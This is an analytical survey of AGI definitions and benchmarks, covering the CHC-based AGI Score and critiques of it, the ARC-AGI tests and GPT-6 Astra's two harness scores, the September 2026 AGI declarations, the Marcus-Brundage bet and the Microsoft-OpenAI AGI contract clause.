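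A model that scores zero in an area could therefore get most of the way to human level on one of its benchmarks without any change in its AGI Score. GPT-5 got zero for visual reasoning, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of one of those five benchmarks. An OpenAI model from May 2024 had scored 43.8% on the same questions, and humans average 88.9%. Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.

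The pass marks are also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil in about the top fifth of those who take it, all of whom chose to study the subject. "A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree isn't enough. The paper scores two models but no people, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would get, though it would almost certainly be less than 100%.

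Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, and here the zero is roughly accurate. The tests are run in a new session, usually after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experience, with external tools switched off. A language model can draw on a very long document during one conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the model, so nothing from it carries over to the next. "A Definition of AGI" compares this to amnesia. It calls feeding in ever longer documents to make up for it a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness.

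An assistant might keep notes on its user and reread them at the start of each session. The rules don't settle whether those notes count as memory or as an external tool, and up to ten points depend on the answer. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

Some accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, report GPT-5's score as 58%. That figure comes from an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*, whose summary table listed five points for GPT-5's working memory, although the detailed scores for that domain added up to four.

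The project's website for *A Definition of AGI* lists no model newer than GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the original scores. The 57% score is therefore for a system that is now 16 months old. Because the definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, anyone can in principle grade a newer system, but two graders may reach different totals.

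In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary research and engineering would probably fix every weakness except memory storage, which needed a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to their essay saying that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

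### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Adding up the domains lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. A system with perfect scores everywhere except memory storage would get 90%, but it would forget every conversation. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and proposes a stricter calculation using the generalised mean:

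M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, written as fractions of full marks, so GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning becomes 0.7. The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest single score.

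The table below applies this to GPT-5. It starts from 58%, as Fourati did, so working memory counts as 0.5. The last column shows the effect of raising only memory storage, from zero to 30%, which Fourati also simulated.

| Exponent p | GPT-5 with a true zero for storage | Fourati's figure for GPT-5 | GPT-5 with storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 58% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 58% |
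| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% | 55% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A single score of zero makes the total zero when p is 0 or less. Raising that score to 30% adds three points to the ordinary average but 50 points to the harmonic mean.

Fourati's headline figure for GPT-5 is 24%, the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati rejects lower exponents because they make the result insensitive to progress outside the weakest domain. This reason is sensible, but the 24% still depends on Fourati's choice of range.

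The more serious weakness is the 16% in the middle row. Fourati replaced every zero with 0.000001 so that a single zero wouldn't make the whole result zero, and the geometric mean is very sensitive to this number. Using a billionth instead would give 8%, while using a hundredth would give 39% and raise the headline figure from 24% to about 36%. Nobody has measured the difference between no ability and almost none, and we can't use the tests to choose the right number because the smallest amount they award is one point out of the ten in a domain.

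Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. This is weak support, since a score on any test depends on how difficult the designers made it.

A mathematician who was born deaf is also a counterexample. They might get no points for auditory processing, and with a true zero, every version of the formula with p at 0 or below would give them an overall score of zero, which is absurd. By contrast, someone who can't form any new memories usually needs constant care. The effect of a missing ability depends on which ability it is, and the generalised mean can't take account of that because it treats all ten domains alike.

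Still, Fourati's basic complaint is right, and *A Definition of AGI* largely concedes it. The paper warns that the total could be misleading, uses the same example of a 90% system with amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores. The complaint affects claims about how far there is still to go, such as the suggestion in the subtitle of Khoja and Hiscott's essay that we are "already halfway to AGI". It also affects Khoja's forecast, since a system could reach 95% with half marks for memory storage. The paper's definition of AGI is unaffected, because a system with full marks in every domain gets 100% whatever the exponent.

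### A general factor in people and in models

Fourati supports the case for balance with the well-known finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor, or *g*, which is the "general intelligence" at the top of the CHC hierarchy.

They measure its strength by how much of the variation in people's test scores a single weighted total can account for. Suppose a large group of people take ten tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The best weighted total would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variation. If the tests didn't correlate at all, no single total could account for more than 10%.

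An old objection is that correlations between test scores don't prove that a single mental ability causes them. The OECD report mentions three kinds of explanation for the pattern, and each can produce the same correlations. One underlying capacity, such as the efficiency of the brain, may help with every test. Or each test may draw on many small mental processes, known as bonds, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. Or abilities may form a network and strengthen each other as a child develops, as when reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

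Also, *g* describes differences between people. If everybody had the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and *g* would disappear, but nobody would be any less intelligent. So the general factor can't settle whether human intelligence is general in the sense LeCun and Hassabis were debating.

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models by treating each model as a person taking the tests. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, describe AGI in these terms, as a reflection of the variation shared across AI systems' performances. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many different capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly and positively with the amount of computing used in training.

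This is what you would expect if models had something like *g*, but differences in company resources could also explain it. A company that spends more on computing probably also has more data and more engineers, and these would improve many scores together. Similarly, rich schools tend to have both better laboratories and better football pitches because money pays for both.

A general factor across models also wouldn't reveal weaknesses that they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model in a study did the same, scores on that test wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything. The study could therefore find a very strong general factor even if none of the models could store memories.

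Gignac and Szodorai also think that the way companies train and test AI produces achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. The difference is like that between a pupil who has practised hundreds of past papers and one who can work out the answers to unfamiliar questions. As a partial safeguard, *A Definition of AGI* recommends rewording the questions or using similar new ones to see whether the score drops.

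### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory classifies abilities by how humans differ from one another. Machines may differ in other ways, so the ten domains could be the wrong ones. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the paper uses human-centred theories of mind to justify arbitrary borders, but accepts that this may be acceptable if AGI must have a mind deeply like ours.

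Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the view that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, which LeCun denies. They also argue, more practically, that testing abilities separately keeps a system's strengths from masking its weaknesses, as they might in a more complicated task.

"A Definition of AGI" gives every domain the same weight. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, but the paper says this doesn't necessarily hold for AI. It describes the equal weights as reflecting "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most, and adds that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the domains are divided. If storing and retrieving memories were a single domain, as in McGrew's list, and the resulting nine domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

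*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but gives half the total weight to sensorimotor ability, on the grounds that having a body is central to human cognition. A system that could think perfectly but not sense or move would score 50% on that measure, whereas *A Definition of AGI* would give full marks to a system that had only ever moved a virtual mouse.

GPT-5's results suggest that the human categories fit machines imperfectly. Of the 43 points it lost, 10 were for memory storage and 16 were for tasks involving images or sound, which the framework divides among visual processing, auditory processing and working memory. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. They suspect the remaining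 problem is mostly perception, not reasoning. If so, a model loses points under several headings for one weakness, and a taxonomy based on machines might have put many of those points under a single heading.

The framework still works well as a checklist of things that educated people can do, and it drew attention to memory when benchmark results in mathematics made GPT-5 look more complete than it was. The total score is harder to interpret, because a test that is informative about people may not be informative about machines. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also learn to deal with clients and notice when a case has gone wrong, so the exam doesn't need to test those things. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, warned in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (early 2025) that an AI that passes the same exam comes with few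 such guarantees. He thought benchmark results were still reasonable for comparing one model with another.

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a human comparison group, which would fill one of the gaps. Researchers would then know what ordinary people score and could see whether a pass mark was too high. But they would still need separate evidence that a machine that matches a person's score can also do the other things that person can do.

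## The ARC-AGI tests and the claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived

Exam results can make an AI model look more capable than it is, because its makers can train it on thousands of similar questions. In 2019 François Chollet tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Suppose two people learn a card game unlike any they have played before, and they reach the same standard, one after five rounds and the other after five hundred. They are now equally skilled, but Chollet would call the quicker learner more intelligent.

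*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AGI, which it says must also solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, has since added a human standard, defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This avoids LeCun's objection that humans aren't general, since a machine only has to match them. But the definition doesn't specify which resources a system must use efficiently, and by September 2026 whether AGI had arrived depended on that.

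### Puzzles that nobody can revise for

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows examples, typically three, of one grid of coloured squares turning into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that children grasp by about the age of four, such as the idea that an object is still the same object after it moves. Two people who tried the private version scored 97% and 98%. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

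Chatbots did badly on the puzzles until companies built models that reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes testing one of the first such models at two levels of computing power, one 172 times the other. It also announced a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. People need about five minutes for one of its puzzles, compared with half a minute for one of the originals. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was scoring 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

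The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. The foundation's evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as plain numbers. The prompt didn't mention the test or any colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This shows that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, but not that Google deliberately trained it for the test.

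### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. According to the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in the earlier ones.

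The designers kept letters, numbers and recognisable objects out of the games, and avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the rest. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its prize competition.

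The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each level, the baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the AI takes *a* actions, its score for the level is:

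S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. The foundation stops a model after five times the baseline, when it could earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so an AI that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

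The score therefore isn't the share of games a model can solve. A model that finished every level of every game but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 7.8%. Most people wouldn't score 100% either, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, and about half of those who succeeded took more actions than the baseline.

### From under 1% to 100%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-3 score |
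|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 100.00% |

The early failures were informative because the foundation could replay every move alongside the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 of these replays. The models usually identified what a button did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never inferred that to copy a target picture it should turn the container the right way and then dip it.

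The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they won by luck and drew false conclusions about the rules. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter until the second level, where it kept Opus from making progress.

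GPT-5.6 was better at this. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto relays the foundation's finding that the model almost always worked out how a game functioned, but failed when winning took a long chain of reasoning. Alberto took its score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, which isn't what the score measures. He also pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored about a twentieth of that three months earlier. If the trend continued, he wrote, models would max out the test by the end of the year, and they did so by September.

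Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented as it played. One of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning a sequence of changes to the mechanisms of two different colours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found these notes unusually precise. When the researchers also let Astra write and run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route and later added others for combat and moving patrols.

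Not every new model can do this. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. So success at the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games, and either of the older tests would have been a very misleading sign of this model's general learning ability.

### Two harnesses, two scores

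Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness gives the model the state of the game and any notes the model saved, but discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can still use it.

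| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed hardly mattered. The adapter also made the test cheaper to run, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

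In March the foundation had said, with good reason, that its official scores would involve no special harness. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. That kind of improvement comes from the people who designed the harness and doesn't transfer to new games.

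OpenAI's features are different because nobody designed them for these games. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, but OpenAI claimed that with two more settings switched on, it beat Opus 5, which had scored 30%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that general settings open to every customer were fair, but anything built around the benchmark was not. The foundation now reports scores from both harnesses. Its results page lists only one score for GPT-6, 99.95%, so the November scores on the same page are probably adapter scores too.

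The 62.7% is the better number for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they can all run under the same conditions. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do for a paying customer. It was also achieved under conditions closer to the human test, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model in the standard harness is like a player who forgets everything between moves except what is on a notepad. The foundation still believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, which is reasonable, although no human tester had to do so.

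OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to GPT-5.6's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra had used a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects that these figures come from different tests, but its headline goes too far. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, eight times GPT-5.6's score, so most of the improvement did not depend on the adapter. The adapter preserves reasoning, which is of little use unless the model can reason its way through the game.

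### "As efficiently as a human can"

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

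By this measure, Astra meets the foundation's definition for these games. But the measure counts only moves in the game, and a model can do any amount of reasoning or calculation between them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that one could also count data, time, computing power and risk, and calls the choice of a single measure an "opinionated decision".

Astra cost more than the human testers in the run where it beat the human baseline. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. The testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. It is fairer to compare the cost per finished game. If only two out of ten people finish a game, paying all ten and adding the bonuses comes to about $138, or $69 per finished game, which is still less than a quarter of what Astra cost per game.

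The gap in energy is much wider. The foundation estimates that a human brain uses about 20 watts, so the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents. Nobody has published how much electricity Astra used, and its price also covers chips, staff and profit. But even if electricity were only 1% of that price, Astra would have used more than 4,000 times as much energy as a brain.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and explains that true intelligence means solving problems "with minimal resources". *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that entrants to the foundation's own competition get one graphics processor for nine hours, but lists no such limit for the leading companies' models. So Astra is far less efficient than a person by the foundation's own standard.

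It would be odd, however, to make money part of the definition of intelligence. If OpenAI cut its prices by 95%, Astra would become cheaper than the human testers without getting any better at learning. We wouldn't call someone less intelligent for needing more food. Cost matters a great deal to whether a company will use an AI in place of a person, but that is a separate question from how intelligent the AI is.

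Prior training is a more serious objection, because Chollet's definition takes account of what a learner already knows. A person who had spent years on thousands of similar games would also need few moves in a new one. The foundation tries to prevent such preparation by keeping its test games secret and making them unlike the public ones. OpenAI says that the two harness settings it changed weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't cover what Astra practised on during training. The result therefore shows that Astra learns efficiently within a new game, but not how much experience it took to make it such a good learner.

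### The declarations

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day see it as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide about Astra. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He was vaguer about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that AI would pass most people's threshold with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

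On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X: "AGI has arrived." It was at least his third such announcement, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He didn't mention that test in September, and nobody has shown that Astra can pass it. Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, but that doesn't make him wrong. The bigger problem is that he gave no definition with the September post, so nobody could check his claim.

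The foundation whose test had produced the most striking evidence for the claim called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was also sceptical. He said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

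A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has links to the field's conference and journal, published a more systematic assessment. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Some other proposed tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The society found that nobody had evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

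It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. The society's example was OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI published the proof within days of the declarations and said that a more capable internal model had produced it, and that Astra had then helped to put it into a form that a computer could check. The distinction matters for a claim about generality because a company may have one model that proves theorems and another that books flights, but none that does both.

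### Ten tasks for 2027

Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, drew up for a bet in December 2024. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that an AI that could do eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

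| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

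The tasks can't all be done by separate specialised systems, but some tailoring is allowed. The bet allows about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task, so the AI doesn't have to be as efficient as a human. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the outcome to depend on progress in robotics.

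Passing this test takes more than an ordinary person's abilities. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have only six points and would still need two achievements from the last row. Almost no human could manage those two, let alone the rest of the list. The list can't have been meant to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, as Roytburg presents it, because the bet came ten months before *A Definition of AGI*. She also quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who says that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was moving playlists from iTunes to Spotify, which took three hours of supervision, but he used GPT-5.6, not Astra.

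The consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of changing the standard. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that he helped write the 2025 definition, which is based on an educated adult, but judged Huang's claim by a list that partly describes superintelligence. The accusation is half right. His list was already 20 months old, so he didn't invent it in response to Astra. But he had since endorsed a lower standard, which was more relevant to a claim about AGI.

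Astra and its successors may not be far from eight. Their results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that they can learn some new video games, but not that they can learn "almost any". Astra has also already helped to turn a difficult proof into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will settle the bet, and they will have to decide what counts as Oscar quality.

### The case that AGI came earlier

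Marcus thinks it is too early to say that AGI has arrived with Astra, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that it was already here. They argue from how language models learn rather than from any test score. A language model is trained only to predict the next word, but to do this well it has to learn a great deal about the world, so it can do things that nobody trained it to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He told Musser that the set of things you can ask such a model to do "becomes open-ended".

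In people, having one skill doesn't guarantee having the others. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation between language and reasoning, so in their case one skill can bring the others with it.

He is right about breadth, which is an important objection to the view that "general" can't describe any machine. But the chatbots of 2023 could attempt far more tasks than they could do well. In spring 2026, models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained members of the public finished in minutes. Whether those models were AGI depends on whether the term requires competence as well as range, and most definitions in use require both.

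Another reply is that current models don't learn on the job over months, as an employee does. In a Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked Brockman whether AGI required continuous learning or whether writing things down was enough. Brockman thought it mattered little whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a notepad, as long as it can learn from people and adapt to what they need.

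That seems right in principle, since nobody would dismiss a doctor for keeping notes. But ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether notes are good enough in practice, because its designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. Learning a job takes much longer, and much of what people learn at work is hard to write down.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data and computing power that today's models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. This is a good goal but a poor test of human-level intelligence, because no human could pass it. A more modest requirement, that a machine should need no more experience than a person, is close to Chollet's original idea and is still a fair basis for objecting to Astra.

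A system that exists only as software can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it fails any definition of AGI that includes manual work, as Gubrud's original one did. It could still meet a definition limited to cognitive tasks. Higher reasoning scores won't settle which kind of definition to use.

### Did the critics move the standard?

People have a long history of deciding that a task didn't require intelligence after all once a machine could do it. Chess and Go are the usual examples. The ARC tests can look like another case of this, since the foundation has produced a harder test each time the scores rose.

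The foundation had said in advance that it would do this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and humans as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new tests as models improve. The foundation also said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. One of Alberto's readers explained this as falsification. If a model fails at something ordinary people find easy, it isn't yet as general as they are, but if it passes, it might still fail at something else.

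This is a sound way to use a test, but it would be unfair if no result could ever count in favour of AGI. Alberto suggested a stopping point when he asked whether we can speak of AGI while someone can still design a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old relies on the same idea. On this view, AGI will have arrived when people who try hard to find such tasks keep failing. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* similarly proposes letting a judge set any task without revealing it in advance, because a fixed set of questions measures generality poorly.

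Supporters of the claim have also changed the standard. Brockman relied on a fuzzy threshold that most people would soon feel AI had crossed, rather than the economic test in OpenAI's charter. Huang dropped his billion-dollar-company test within six months.

The foundation's next test may be harder to defend than its last one. The foundation is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build better versions of itself. These abilities are important to monitor, but most people have never invented anything significant and couldn't improve an AI model. If ordinary people would also fail the test, a low score can't show that a machine is less capable than they are.

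## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019–2026

Until April 2026, some of the published terms of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed, but none did by the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September. For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so someone had to be able to decide when that had happened. The companies changed the arrangement several times, then dropped it before OpenAI had formally declared AGI.

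| Terms | Who would decide | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Rights to the AGI system | Company statements; the contract itself in 2026 |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Access to later models | Press reports |
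| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Exclusive rights, a share of OpenAI's revenue, access to research methods | Company statement |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing | Company statement; press reports for the size of the cap |

### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit and needed money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product would distract it from research, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The licence would not cover AGI. According to The Decoder, the aim was to keep one profit-driven company from having sole control of technology that might change the world.

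The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract used the AGI standard in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's non-profit board, which had six members in 2023, would decide when a system met that standard.

OpenAI's announcement of the deal described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and do so in more fields than any one human. Its example was a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Such a tool might be unable to do most jobs. A system that drove lorries, answered phones and kept accounts better than people do might do much of the work people are paid for without being a world expert in anything.

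The charter's wording also leaves a lot open. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and it isn't clear whether a system without a body could qualify. The standard also changes over time, because a task's price usually falls when machines take it over, so the task makes up less of the economy's value. The board would have had to settle these questions while OpenAI stood to gain from a decision that it had reached AGI. Siegler calls this a "huge conflict of interest", even though the board was supposed to consult Microsoft.

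Microsoft probably accepted the clause because AGI seemed remote. GeekWire quotes internal emails from around 2018 in which Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarises, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it signed anyway.

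The clause may also have made little difference to Microsoft at first. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, so it could hold something back without declaring AGI. By 2025 Microsoft had much more to lose. According to Quartz (2026), it had invested about $13 billion and had exclusive rights that lasted until AGI.

### A threshold of $100 billion

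In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under this test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

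Neither company had disclosed this agreement, and press accounts of it differ. The Information describes profit as the only test. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes profit as a second trigger, alongside a declaration by the board.

The figure makes financial sense. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first group, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit. Once its systems could pay the investors what they were owed, OpenAI could reasonably separate from Microsoft. The threshold also protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI wasn't yet profitable, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with it.

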